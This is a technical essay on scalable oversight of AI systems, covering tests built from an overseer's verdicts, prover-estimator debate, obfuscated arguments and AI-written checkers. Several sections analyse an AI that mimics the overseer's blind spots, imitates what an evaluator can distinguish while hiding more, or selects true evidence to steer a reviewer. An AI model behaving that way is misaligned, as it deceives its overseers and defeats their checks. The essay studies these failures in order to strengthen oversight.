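The main objection to the relative class is that passing can mean two very different things. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 code changes are faulty. Half of the faults are ordinary ones, which W always catches. The other half are timing faults, which appear only when two users act at the same moment, and W always misses them. W therefore rejects 500 changes and approves 9,500. Assume that no small circuit can pick out the timing faults either. Now compare three AIs:

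| AI | Reference: later failures | Reference: W's verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Gives all 1,000 faulty changes 100% and the rest 0% | Passes | Fails, advantage 0.05 |
| Gives the 500 changes W rejects 100% and the rest 0% | Fails, advantage 0.05 | Passes |
| Gives the 500 changes W rejects 100% and the rest 5.3% | Passes | Fails, advantage 0.05 |

If W's verdicts are the reference outcomes, the AI that predicts W's approval passes every test, however large, and the AI that is right about every change fails. Training or selecting AIs this way rewards them for sharing the overseer's blind spot.

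When later failures are the reference, the approval-predicting AI fails the test "W approves the change and it is faulty", because this happens 500 times in reality and never in the generated outcomes. W can run this test even if it can't recognise a timing fault, since it only has to compare its own approvals with the record of failures.

But the third AI also passes, and it can't tell which changes have timing faults. For every change that W approves, it predicts the average fault rate in that group, 500/9,500. Passing therefore means that W's judgement adds nothing, beyond the tolerance, to the AI's predictions. Suppose W flags a tenth of all changes and the overseer shifts the AI's predictions for those changes by a fixed amount. If the AI passes at ε = 0.02, no such shift can reduce its squared error by more than 0.02²/0.1 = 0.004. This limit is a good reason to stop overruling the AI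 based on W's judgement, but it doesn't show that the AI finds the faults W misses.

If the team never merges the changes W rejects, it can't observe whether they would have failed later. It could run a random sample of them in an isolated copy of the system. It could also pay for expert verdicts, but if a specialist needs a day per change, the 400 cases needed to confirm one failed test at ε = 0.05 would take more than a year and a half of working days. The guarantee would then be limited by the specialist's judgement, so it would again exclude any timing faults the specialist misses.

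### Why a larger network may pass a smaller one's tests

There is some reason to expect a strong AI to pass a weaker AI's tests without any correction. Suppose a developer trains a neural network to minimise squared error. Let δ be the gap between its error and the lowest error possible for a network of its size. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, proved that

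for every k and every α > 0, and for all but at most (k + 2)/α network sizes n, every n-node network with gap δ satisfies |E[c(x, p(x))·(y − p(x))]| ≤ √(α + δ) for every test c that a k-node network can compute.

The tests can use the prediction, so this is a form of multicalibration. Suppose W is a network with w nodes. A test that calls W q times and adds s nodes of its own is then a network of about s + qw nodes, so the theorem covers W's relative class if k is at least that large.

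The proof uses the correction step, which lowers the squared error by at least β² when a test exposes an error of size β. The corrected predictor is itself a network with n + k + 2 nodes. So if k + 2 extra nodes can lower the best possible error by at most α, then β² is at most α + δ. The best possible error starts at 1 or less and never rises as networks grow, so adding k + 2 nodes can lower it by more than α at no more than (k + 2)/α network sizes.

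For tests of a million nodes and an error of 0.05, perfect training leaves up to 400 million exceptional sizes. That is a small share of the sizes up to 100 billion, but the theorem guarantees nothing about one particular network with 100 million nodes. Błasiok and colleagues also prove that, for simpler predictors that use only n features of the case, the number of exceptional sizes matches their bound up to a constant factor. A developer can avoid exceptional sizes by adding a penalty of α/(k + 2) per node to the squared error and letting the penalty determine the network's size.

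The assumption about training is harder to satisfy. An error of 0.05 requires a gap below 0.0025. Błasiok and colleagues call their model highly unrealistic because it assumes unlimited data and computation. They make no claim about gradient descent, the usual training method, and in 2023 they knew of no experiments that measured multicalibration in large networks trained on massive datasets. Their theorem makes it plausible that a well-trained AI passes W's tests, but an overseer should still run them. The developer has reason to welcome the results, since they can use any failed test to make the AI more accurate.

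The theorem also doesn't answer the objection about reference outcomes. In the formula, y is whatever the network learned to predict. A network trained on W's approvals becomes multicalibrated with respect to those approvals, and better training makes it reproduce W's mistakes more reliably.

### Finding where people still add information

*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) offers a method for testing whether W's judgement adds anything. The method takes a class of algorithms and divides the cases into groups within which each algorithm's covariance with the outcome is at most α. The cases in a group are therefore effectively indistinguishable to these algorithms. The method then checks whether a person's predictions still track the outcome within a group.

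If the person's predictions covary with the outcome within a group, a straight-line fit to those predictions has a squared error on that group at least 4·Cov² − 2α lower than that of any algorithm in the class, where Cov is the covariance and 2α is an allowance. For example, suppose half the changes in a group are faulty, and a reviewer flags 70% of the faulty ones and 30% of the sound ones. The covariance is 0.10, so the fit improves on the algorithms by at least 0.04 − 2α. If the algorithms answer only yes or no, a covariance above √(α/2) also means that none of them can fully account for what the reviewer knows.

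Alur and colleagues tried this on 500 chest X-rays, using eight algorithms from the leaderboard of a public competition to detect atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung. They compared the algorithms with three radiologists and took the majority vote of five other radiologists as the truth. The radiologists and the algorithms did about equally well over all 500 X-rays. But every algorithm classified the same 148 X-rays (29.6%) as positive, and the radiologists could partly tell which of those patients had the condition. The three radiologists detected 84.0%, 72.6% and 93.4% of the patients with it, and correctly cleared 42.9%, 47.6% and 19.0% of those without it, respectively.

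These rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had atelectasis. Answering "positive" every time would be right 106 times, while the radiologists were right 107, 97 and 107 times. Replacing the algorithms with a radiologist would hardly have improved accuracy, but combining their answers with a radiologist's could improve the probabilities. Of the patients the first radiologist called "positive", 79% had the condition, compared with 49% of those called "negative". An AI that gave everyone in the group the average probability of 72% would fail a relative test at ε = 0.02, because a distinguisher that checks whether the X-ray is in this group and the radiologist's verdict matches the outcome has an advantage of about 0.03.

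Alur and colleagues regard their result as a lower bound on what radiologists can add, since the radiologists saw only the X-ray and not the patient. However, the ground truth was also a vote of radiologists. If radiologists tend to misread certain X-rays in the same way, one who makes that shared mistake is scored as correct.

The other experiment used real events as the reference. People looked at photos of groups who had tried an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each group had succeeded. The algorithm, which was multicalibrated against an infinite class of small decision trees, was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best set of human judges. But the human guesses still carried information about the outcome at every level of the algorithm's predictions. The judges saw the whole photo, while the algorithm received only 33 features extracted from it, so the judges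 may simply have had more information.

An overseer can use the same method on an AI code reviewer by sorting past changes into bands by the AI's score and checking whether human verdicts predict later faults within each band. People should keep reviewing the bands where their verdicts predict faults. But this result can go out of date. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier experiments in which simple oversight methods had seemed to work. They concluded that the human evaluators probably did well partly because they knew things the models did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

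### Errors the overseer makes every time

Repeating a question or adding reviewers removes random errors but not systematic ones, such as W's failure to see timing faults. The harm from systematic errors depends on how W's answers are used. When the reference outcomes are later events, W's answers are only evidence about them, and a reviewer who is always wrong is as useful to a test as one who is always right. When W's answers are themselves the reference outcomes, the AI has to predict W's systematic errors too.

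Sometimes W's answers are the best available. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction of questions, say 1%, but that no one knows which. In its proposal, one AI argues for a claim, and an opposing AI may change the human answers to up to 1% of all questions. If both AIs have unlimited computing power, the first can win only if its argument holds up no matter which answers the opponent changes.

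This may demand too much. A commenter on the proposal points out that the questions bearing on a particular claim could easily make up less than 1% of all questions. The opponent could then rewrite every answer relevant to that claim.

The proposal also depends on which questions the 1% refers to. W may be wrong about 1% of the changes that programmers normally write and about far more of those that an AI writes. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation pressure concentrates an AI's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. If the kinds of changes W misjudges are 20 times as common in the AI's work, the error rate becomes 20%. The overseer can always see which questions the AI's work raises, so it should measure W's errors on those by giving a sample to a larger team with more time, though the estimate is only as accurate as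 the team's answers. Another suggestion is to raise the assumed error rate until the system stops making progress and then lower it a little, but this bases the rate on what lets the system make progress rather than on how often people are wrong.

### Answering as the overseer expects

The AI that predicts W's approval is an example of a more general problem. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) describes an evaluator by how it sorts inputs into cells, where two inputs share a cell if the evaluator can't tell them apart. A system that draws all of the evaluator's distinctions and some finer ones can work out which cell an input belongs to and answer using only that information. It then behaves identically to a system that can draw only the evaluator's distinctions. A system that confuses two inputs can't hide this in the same way, because it has to answer both alike. If they need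 different answers, an evaluator that tests both will see it fail. A system that passes can therefore draw at least the distinctions the tests require, and may be able to draw finer ones.

In Mahran's example, a judge grades worked solutions by their final digit and ignores the reasoning, which is either valid or flawed. There are 20 possible solutions, but the judge can only sort them into ten groups, one for each digit. A system that reads the reasoning and always reports it as valid looks the same to this judge as a system that never reads it. Adding a second judge who reads only the reasoning exposes the false reports, but doesn't show whether the system is hiding something or can't follow the reasoning.

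The theorem shows that such imitation is possible, but it doesn't show that any system will do it. The system needs an accurate model of the evaluator, and the theory doesn't establish whether the system can compute the right answers. Real perception is also noisier than Mahran's sharply divided cells.

Mahran's remedies are evaluators that draw finer or different distinctions, and sources of information that the AI can't influence. A second reviewer with the same training as W adds little, but a weaker reviewer who knows about timing faults adds a lot. A record of later failures is also a source the AI can't influence, provided it can't edit the record, which is another reason to prefer later events as the reference outcomes. But much can still remain hidden, as with the third AI in the table, which gives each of W's cells its average fault rate.

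### True but selected evidence

W's answers also depend on what W sees, which the AI often decides. For example, an AI might truthfully tell a reviewer that a change passed all 40 automated checks without mentioning that none of them covers the new login code, and the reviewer might then approve the change.

Holland and colleagues study this freedom in a form of debate where an AI reports a probability for each step of a long computation and an opponent can challenge any report. In their example, an AI that has to show a bridge is unsafe picks evidence that also hints at neglected maintenance, which the judge never asked about. They prove that an AI can shift every report by a small amount Δ and still win about as often. The information the transcript reveals about the hidden question grows at least in proportion to Δ² times the number of steps, until little is left to reveal.

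It takes millions of steps to reveal much, because the theorem allows only shifts below 1/2,400 even when the computation is not very sensitive to errors in single steps. The theorem also measures how much information gets through, not whether the judge ends up believing something false. It doesn't model a short, persuasive summary, which is probably the greater danger to a human reviewer.

As a remedy, Holland and colleagues let the opponent challenge the average shift over a window of recent steps. A window of 256 steps is enough to catch a constant shift of 1/2,400. With this window, an AI that shifts its reports wins at most one time in 150, while an honest AI with a true claim still wins at least three times in five. Longer windows catch smaller shifts but give the judge more to check.

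A simpler precaution for the relative class is to make what W sees part of each test. The class should include tests in which W reads the code without the AI's summary, or asks directly about the automated checks. If W's unaided verdict predicts later faults better than the AI does, the AI fails one of these tests, even if W would have approved the same changes after reading the summary.

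## Another AI as the tester in prover-estimator debate

Tests built from the overseer's own answers can show that an AI misses something, but they can't identify a fault that the overseer can't recognise. Another AI of about the same strength might find it. In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, one AI defends an answer, another attacks it and a person judges the result. In the recursive version, the defender splits its claim into smaller ones, the attacker picks one it considers false, and they repeat this until the disputed claim is small enough for a person to judge. An argument about a large code change might narrow to which version of a library the servers run, which the judge can look up without reading the change.

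### Obfuscated arguments

This works only if the attacker can find the false part. Beth Barnes pointed out in 2020 that it may be unable to, even when it can detect that the claim as a whole is false.

Let x be the product of two secret primes of 300 digits each. The Miller–Rabin test quickly shows that x isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find the factors on an ordinary computer. Suppose the defender claims that x is prime. It splits the numbers from 2 to √x into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false. The attacker knows this but can't tell which one, so it has to guess. The defender then splits the range the attacker picks into ten again, and so on for about 300 rounds. The attacker has about one chance in 10^300 of reaching the factor.

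If x had been prime, the honest argument would have looked exactly the same, so the judge can't reject arguments of this form without rejecting true ones. Code can have the same problem. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) describes a change that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but even its author may not know where they are. Barnes also encountered obfuscated arguments in experiments with human debaters.

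An earlier remedy, doubly-efficient debate, makes the defender write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. For code, the defender would have to write documentation in advance that covers every possible criticism.

### How the protocol works

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, no longer require the attacker to find the flaw. It only has to estimate how likely each smaller claim is to be true. The defender is now the prover and the attacker is the estimator. A debate with d levels goes like this:

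1. The prover answers a question yes or no, and the estimator gives a probability that the correct answer is yes.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right.
3. The prover splits the claim into q subclaims. An agreed rule, such as "true if most of the subclaims are true", turns answers to the subclaims into an answer to the claim.
4. The estimator gives a probability to each of the 2^q possible combinations of answers.
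5. A trusted source of randomness draws one combination from those probabilities, and the rule turns it into a 1 or a 0. If the prover said "too low", it gains this result minus the probability in dispute. If it said "too high", it loses that amount. The estimator's payoff is the opposite.
6. The prover picks a subclaim, and the two return to step 2 with the probability that the estimator gave it.
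7. After d splits, a person judges the claim that remains, and this verdict replaces the random draw.

The stakes grow by a fixed factor ρ at each level and reach 1 at the person's verdict. At the start, the prover also gets a small reward of 1/ρ^(d+1) if a random draw from the estimator's first probability matches its answer.

Suppose the prover claims that a code change is sound because it passes at least two of three test suites. The estimator gives the claim a 40% probability, which the prover calls too low. If the estimator then gives each suite an independent 90% chance of passing, the chance that at least two pass is 97.2%, and the prover gains an average of 0.572 times the stakes. The estimator could avoid this by giving the suites lower probabilities, but then the prover can dispute one of those. An estimator that starts with a false probability must eventually contradict itself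 or face the person's verdict.

In the factoring example, the estimator can say that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and that each is equally likely to contain it. The estimator is then certain that x isn't prime, but it gives each subclaim that a particular range contains no factor a 90% chance of being true. Suppose the prover picks a range at random and says that 90% is too low, and the truth about that range is then revealed. The prover gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten, so on average it gains nothing.

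### The prover's own strategy is the test

The prover gains only if it can detect an error in the estimator's probabilities and identify whether the probability is too high or too low, so its strategy acts as a distinguisher. The estimator is the predictor. The reference outcomes are the correct answers to the subclaims, and the generated outcomes are answers drawn from the estimator's probabilities. In a typical test, the prover sees the subclaims and probabilities and chooses a subclaim and a direction, which is then checked against the answer to that subclaim. The test's advantage is the prover's expected gain from that choice, before multiplying by the stakes.

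The class consists of small circuits that call the prover up to q times. Like the class for an overseer W, it is a relative class, but W's abilities put a fixed limit on the tests, whereas these tests become more capable as the prover does. The estimator can respond to stronger tests because its own strategy also calls the prover. For example, a prover that can secretly locate the factor would always pick one of the nine other ranges and gain 0.1 each time. By calling this prover, the estimator can see which range it avoids and adjust its probabilities.

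In the comments on the 2025 post, Irving says that the estimator must know what the prover knows, for instance by seeing its reasoning or context, and that the two should be similar models. The argument fails without such access, and it gives no guarantee when a weak estimator faces a much stronger prover.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two main results:

- **Completeness.** Suppose that the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and that its splits are stable (a condition explained below), each on all but a fraction γ of questions. Then on at least 1 − 2γ of questions an honest prover can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), however powerful the estimator.
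- **Soundness.** For every prover and every η > 0, there is an estimator of limited size that holds the prover's average payoff to at most c/ρ^(d+1) + η, where c is the share of questions the prover answers correctly.

An honest prover therefore earns the full 1/ρ^(d+1), while one that is right 70% of the time earns at most 0.7 of that, plus η. To prove soundness, Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that each level adds little more than 2δ to the prover's payoff if no test has an advantage above δ. They set δ to η/(2d + 1) to keep the total within η.

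These payoffs are averages over questions, so the judge may still reach the wrong verdict on any one of them. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a later protocol with a guarantee for each question. Any systematic errors in the person's verdicts carry over to both protocols.

### What the estimator's probabilities cost

The estimator comes from the correction procedure used for small circuits, adapted to N = 2^q possible combinations of answers. It starts by giving each combination a probability of 1/N, so its squared error, summed over the combinations, is less than 1. Each correction for a failed test f moves the probabilities by δ/N times f and reduces the squared error by at least

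2·(δ/N)·δ − (δ/N)²·N = δ²/N,

because f is at most 1 in absolute value for each of the N combinations. There are therefore at most N/δ² rounds.

Each round has to evaluate the test on all N combinations, and each evaluation calls the prover up to q times. The total number of calls per level is about

q·N²/δ² = q·2^(2q)/δ².

With three subclaims and δ = 0.01, there are 8 combinations and at most 80,000 rounds. Each round takes 8 × 3 = 24 calls, so the total is at most 1.92 million calls, leaving out constants. With ten subclaims, the total rises to about 105 billion.

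Brown-Cohen and colleagues state a larger bound, which grows as q·2^(3q)/δ² and comes to 15.4 million for three subclaims. They add a factor of 2^q for writing out all the probabilities, but the procedure already produces all of them in each round, so the smaller bound seems to be enough for the number of calls.

They describe the estimator's effort as comparable to the prover's, which is true in the sense that the ratio doesn't depend on how hard the subclaims are, so the estimator never has to factor x. But the ratio is 1.92 million at each level, so their computing power is far from equal. The running time of an earlier algorithm by Dwork and colleagues grows only in proportion to 2^q, but it includes a factor as large as the number of weights in the debaters' neural networks, which makes it much worse when q is small.

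### One estimator for each prover

Soundness means that for every prover there is an estimator that limits that prover's payoff, but different provers may need different estimators. The prover decides which subclaims come up, and the estimator's probabilities only have to be right on average over those. If the prover learns to split claims differently, or to rule out half of the ten ranges, the old estimator may start to lose.

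Training would therefore have to let the estimator adapt. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover, so that the prover always learns from debates against an estimator whose strategy is nearly the best response to its own. Game theorists call the result a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it.

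Nobody can run the correction procedure to find this response, because each step needs the correct answers to the subclaims, which take exponential computing power to obtain. The theorem shows only that a good estimator of limited size exists. UK AISI suspects that the exponential time is unavoidable and asks for a proof or a counterexample, as well as natural assumptions under which a faster construction would work. It also asks whether anyone can remove one of the factors in the bound on the estimator's computing power or prove it necessary, and whether another protocol could lead to honest answers with less computation.

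### Why true arguments have to be stable

A split is ρ-stable if small errors about the subclaims can't add up to a much larger error about the claim. More exactly, if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most e, then the combined answer must be wrong with probability at most ρ·e, even if the errors occur in the worst possible combination. (The 2025 version of the paper defined stability differently, which caused an error in the main theorem.) Some examples, for claims that are true:

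| Rule | State of the evidence | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| All three subclaims must hold | All three hold | 3 |
| At least two of three must hold | All three hold | 1.5 |
| Most studies must support a drug | Two thirds do | 4 |
| Most of 101 studies must support a drug | 51 do | 51 |

For the drug that two thirds of the studies support, overturning the majority means reversing a sixth of all studies. If that sixth is chosen at random from the supporting studies, each supporting study has a 1/4 chance of being reversed, so ρ is 4.

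Stability limits how well an estimator can hide a false probability. Suppose a debate has five levels and ρ = 1.5, and the estimator's first probability for a true claim is 0.6 too low. To stay consistent, it must be wrong by at least 0.6/1.5 = 0.4 about some subclaim, and an honest prover picks that subclaim. The error shrinks by at most a factor of 1.5 per level, while the stakes grow by the same factor. At the end, the error is still at least 0.079. The false probability reduces the prover's initial reward by only 0.053, so the estimator loses more than it gains.

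Suppose the protocol keeps ρ = 1.5, but each claim splits into ten subclaims that must all hold. A dishonest estimator can give a true claim probability 0 and say that exactly one of its ten subclaims is false, with each equally likely to be the false one. These probabilities are consistent, and the estimator is wrong by only 0.1 about each subclaim. After five such splits, it is wrong by only 0.00001, so an honest prover earns 0.00001 instead of the 0.088 it would get against an honest estimator.

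The estimator used the same kind of probabilities to defeat the false claim that x is prime. The protocol can't distinguish the argument for that claim from a true argument of the same form, so it rejects both. This is why the protocol's usefulness depends on stability, though its soundness proof doesn't assume it. An AI that knows a true answer will lose if its only argument for it is unstable, and instability doesn't help a false argument win.

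Commenting on the 2025 post, Barnes fairly points out that the protocol doesn't solve the original examples, since the problem was to tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones. Barnes also objects that the stability condition excludes any argument in which every step has to be correct, such as a mathematical proof. Under the corrected definition, every split into q subclaims is at least q-stable, so the protocol can allow such arguments by setting ρ = q. But this reduces the honest prover's payoff to 1/q^(d+1), which is smaller than the chance of finding a single flaw by guessing at each level. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols could require machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and use debate for the rest.

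The estimator also needs more calls when ρ is large. To guarantee correct answers to more than 90% of questions, the equilibrium theorem sets η to 0.02/ρ^(d+1). With three subclaims, five levels and ρ = 1.5, δ is about 0.00016, and the estimator needs 7.5 billion calls per level. With ρ = 3, it needs 31 trillion. A person could judge all 243 claims at the bottom of such a tree with far less work. The number of calls grows roughly as ρ^(2d) and the number of bottom claims as q^d, so this estimator saves work only in much deeper trees, and only if ρ² is less than q.

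Several pieces of evidence can make an argument stable without making it right. If all three test suites copy the same mistake from a specification, a change can pass them all and still be faulty. UK AISI warns that an AI might offer many pieces of evidence that look independent but share a source, and it lists recognising this as a separate open problem.

### Honesty as a weaker goal than correctness

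Under the soundness theorem, the AI earns reward for correct answers, but it cannot know the answers to some questions. UK AISI would like a definition of honesty that is weaker than correctness, and hopes that debate could then return the AI's best guess while requiring less stability and less computation. Its candidate definition requires that no small circuit that can call the AI be more than about ε better than chance at telling the AI's correct runs from its incorrect ones.

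Suppose an AI reviews 1,000 code changes and gets 100 wrong. A circuit then calls the AI again to check whether each verdict was right. If the AI casts doubt on 60 of the 100 wrong verdicts and only 90 of the 900 right ones, it fails, because it could have used this information in its verdicts and didn't. An AI that gets verdicts wrong because it can't recognise timing faults is not being dishonest, and it passes as long as no small circuit that calls it can recognise them either.

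The candidate still needs work, because an honest AI could fail the test without hiding anything. If the AI may answer only yes or no, it will be surer of some verdicts than of others, and a circuit that queries its confidence can pick out many of the errors. Letting the AI state probabilities would help, if the circuits then had to look for errors among cases with the same stated probability, as in multicalibration. A circuit could also repeat the same question ten times and flag the cases where the answers differ, but an AI could fail that test through carelessness rather than dishonesty.

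### Training language models to play the game

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, one as prover and the other as estimator. Each debate was about whether a given answer to a multiple-choice question was correct. The questions came from QuALITY and were about passages of several thousand words. Two stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, took the place of the human judge, with a majority vote over repeated checks.

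Training ran for up to 100 iterations, with three debates per question. After each iteration, Guan and Hou trained the estimator to reduce the squared error of its probabilities. They updated the prover by reinforcement learning only every fifth iteration, to give the estimator time to respond, as the theory recommends.

Neither model clearly improved. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6, and its squared error fluctuated without steadily falling. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed from the original model's. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better, although the largest trained for four days. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims drifted from the original claim, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level even though it had the passage.

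Guan and Hou's evidence is too weak to support their claim that the failure is structural rather than a result of small scale, and that it comes from a mismatch between the game's incentives and gradient-based training. The models were small and the debates shallow. The prover barely changed during training, so we can't tell where successful training would lead. There were also no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, so the experiment didn't test the protocol's defence against obfuscation. Guan and Hou acknowledge these limits and say their results don't refute the theory.

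The results are compatible with the theorem. Completeness assumes a prover that can answer all its subclaims and split claims sensibly, and this one could not. Soundness assumes an estimator that may call the prover millions of times, while here the estimator was a single model of the same size as the prover. A prover that can't find the estimator's errors should gain almost nothing, which is roughly what happened. The estimator's training also differed from the protocol by using the judge's verdicts on individual subclaims. In real oversight, many subclaims would be too hard for anyone to label.

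The experiment is more informative about training. Gradient descent may not find a good estimator even if one exists, and errors by the judge can easily hide the learning signal. This signal is weak even in theory, since the payoff difference between honest and dishonest provers shrinks as 1/ρ^(d+1). Guan and Hou propose checking the judge first, then training the estimator on a fixed set of subclaims until its probabilities are reliable, and then training both models together. An overseer would learn whether the protocol works from the last step in their plan, a test on deep arguments with hidden flaws.

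### Refereed learning

Prover-estimator debate doesn't assume that either AI is honest. An overseer who can assume that one of the two is honest, without knowing which, can get a stronger guarantee. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) studies this setting for a learner that uses two provers to help it choose the more accurate of two models. The method is meant for problems where true labels are expensive, such as predicting how proteins interact, where each label requires a laboratory experiment.

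In their simplest protocol, the learner draws about 1/η² cases, or 400 at η = 0.05, and asks both provers for the models' predictions and the true labels. If the provers agree on everything, the learner accepts their answers. If they disagree, it checks one disputed value itself and accepts the remaining answers of whichever prover was right. It can then choose a model whose error rate is within about η of the better one's, after checking at most one label. The provers still have to obtain the other labels, so the protocol saves work only for the overseer.

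Random cases are of little use when the models rarely disagree. If two AI code reviewers differ on one change in 10,000, a random sample of 400 changes has a 96% chance of containing no disagreements. The learner instead needs a random sample of the disagreements. When the models answer yes or no, exactly one of them is right in each disagreement. Ignoring constants, about 1 + 1/ε² disagreements, or 101 at ε = 0.1, are then enough to find a model whose error rate is at most 1 + ε times the better model's.

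The provers have to show that this sample is fair, which requires counting the disagreements in any part of the set of cases. One prover states the total and the count for each half of the set. If the total is false, at least one of the half counts must be false, and the other prover points to it. They repeat this with that half until a single case remains, which the learner checks. For cases of n bits, this takes n rounds.

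This is recursive debate again, and it works only if the honest prover can tell which half is wrong. Counting the factors of x in a range is a sum of the same kind, so a prover with limited computing power could face an obfuscated argument here too. Canetti and colleagues avoid the problem by allowing the provers exponential time. They prove that a general protocol with this kind of guarantee needs exponential time, assuming certain standard problems are as hard as computer scientists believe. The provers can work quickly in special cases, such as when each model depends on only a few known features.

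Assuming that one prover is honest also means assuming that it reports the true labels, which takes more than good intentions. Two AIs with similar training may both miss the same timing fault. They would then agree on the wrong label, and the learner would have no dispute to check.

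## Checkers that AI systems write or improve

An overseer can use AI to build or improve its own checkers instead of having two AIs argue. How the AI helps determines what passing those checkers proves.

If an AI writes tests that then run on their own, the guarantee covers only those tests. If it writes 1,000 tests, the class has 1,000 members, however capable the AI is. The tests could be programs that look for patterns in code changes, or unit tests, which run a piece of code and compare its output with the expected output. A unit test becomes a distinguisher when the overseer counts how often a change both fails it and later proves faulty.

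If an AI critic points out problems before the overseer gives a verdict, the guarantee covers tests that call the overseer and this critic together, which form the relative class for an assisted overseer. This class can be richer than the overseer's own, because people often recognise a flaw once someone points to it. But the class changes whenever the developer updates the critic, so results for the old critic don't carry over to the new one.

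If a developer trains a classifier to separate real outcomes from those the AI's predictions imply, the guarantee covers that one classifier.

When an AI looks for a test that the overseen system fails and finds none, the result covers only the tests it tried. People usually want to extend the result to a wider class of tests, but they can do so only if the search would very probably have found a failure if any test in that class exposed one. Theorists assume that a search oracle can do this, but the overseer has to measure how reliably a language model does it.

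A failed test is easier to trust than a passed one. If the reference outcomes are later events, the overseer can measure the test's advantage without knowing who wrote it or why it works.

### Tests chosen after seeing the data

That measurement needs labelled cases that were not used to choose the test. Suppose half of all code changes are faulty, at random, and the AI correctly gives each a 50% chance, so no test has any real advantage. Another AI writes 1,000 tests, each of which picks an arbitrary half of the changes and outputs yes when a change in that half is faulty. The overseer runs them all on 400 labelled cases, which is about enough for one test at ε = 0.05.

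Each measured advantage has a standard error of about 0.018, so it will exceed 0.05 by chance in about one test in 200. About five of the 1,000 tests will therefore seem to expose an error when there is none. If those five are rerun on 400 new cases, each has the same one-in-200 chance of exceeding 0.05, so the false failures nearly always disappear.

If the AI sees the outcomes before it writes the checker, it can list the 200 or so faulty changes. The test "is on the list and is faulty" then has an advantage of 0.25 on the old cases and none on new ones. Reusing cases can also hide a real failure. If a developer keeps correcting a system on the same 400 cases, the system will eventually learn their outcomes and pass.

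Without fresh cases, the sample must be large enough for every test the AI might have written. With ε = 0.05 and constants set to 1, that means about 2,800 cases for a fixed list of 1,000 tests, and about 277,000 for all programs of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters. Choosing a test on old cases and measuring it on 400 new ones requires far less data.

### Training a classifier as the distinguisher

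Chen and Lei (2026), in *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference*, use this kind of split to test a system's predicted probabilities:

1. For each labelled case, draw a second outcome from the system's prediction. Every case now has a real and a generated version.
2. On half of the cases, train a classifier to estimate how likely a version is to be generated.
3. On the other half, compare every real version with every generated one. Let T be the share of comparisons in which the generated version gets the higher score.
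4. Report a failure if T exceeds 1/2 + δ by more than chance would explain, where δ is the chosen tolerance.

T is about 0.5 for a classifier that can't tell the versions apart and 1 for a perfect one. For the best possible classifier, T exceeds 0.5 by at least half the largest advantage of any test, and by no more than that full advantage. So if the method shows an excess of at least 0.10, some test has an advantage of at least 0.10.

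Splitting the cases leaves only half of them for training. Chen and Lei also offer a version that divides the cases into five parts, trains on four and measures on the fifth, then repeats this until each part has been used for measurement. This works if changing a single case barely alters the trained classifier.

The classifier's quality affects the chance of detecting a real failure but not the rate of false alarms. In simulations where the predictions were exactly right, the rotating version reported a failure in 3.6% to 5.2% of runs, against a target of 5%. When only five of 200 features mattered, a classifier designed to pick out a few features detected errors more reliably than two general-purpose ones.

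A pass in Chen and Lei's test supports a claim only about the classifiers that training produced, although they describe their distinguisher class as all classifiers trained on the labelled cases. In their test on images of handwritten digits, two predictors, a random forest and a boosted-tree model called XGBoost, were both right 95% of the time. The method showed an excess of at least 0.12 for the random forest and at least 0.014 for XGBoost, and Chen and Lei conclude that XGBoost is the better model. They may well be right, but XGBoost's true excess could be larger than 0.014. The distinguisher was also an XGBoost model, so it could tend to miss the same patterns as the predictor, even though it had almost five times as much training data.

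### Unit tests: bugs found and false alarms

AI-written unit tests now find at least as many bugs as human-written ones. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), AI-written tests detected 20 of 29 real bugs from the history of Python projects, while existing human-written tests detected five. This comparison may overstate the AI's advantage, because bugs often enter a project's history by slipping past its existing human-written tests. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests* (2026) reports only that the two kinds of test are comparable on four measures of quality.

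A checker has to pass correct code as well as find bugs, since one that flagged everything would find every bug. *SAFuzz* (2026) examined a popular test-writing tool and found that, on average, 21% of the tool's tests for each problem expected an output that the function doesn't produce. If the function is correct, each of these tests is a false alarm.

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou (2026) had language models write both code and tests. When the models wrote tests after faulty code, the tests often repeated the code's mistakes and detected only 14% of faults, significantly fewer than tests written independently. An overseer should therefore ask for tests based on the specification, from a model that hasn't seen the code.

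A test's false alarms do little harm when later faults are the reference outcomes, because a test that flags changes at random has no advantage. But when the test's verdict is itself the reference outcome, each false alarm is a wrong label.

### Critics that help a weaker judge

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, an early OpenAI paper, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained models to write critiques of code. The critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, and on naturally occurring errors, people preferred their critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist, but human reviewers working with a critic reported fewer of these than the critic alone and caught about as many real bugs.

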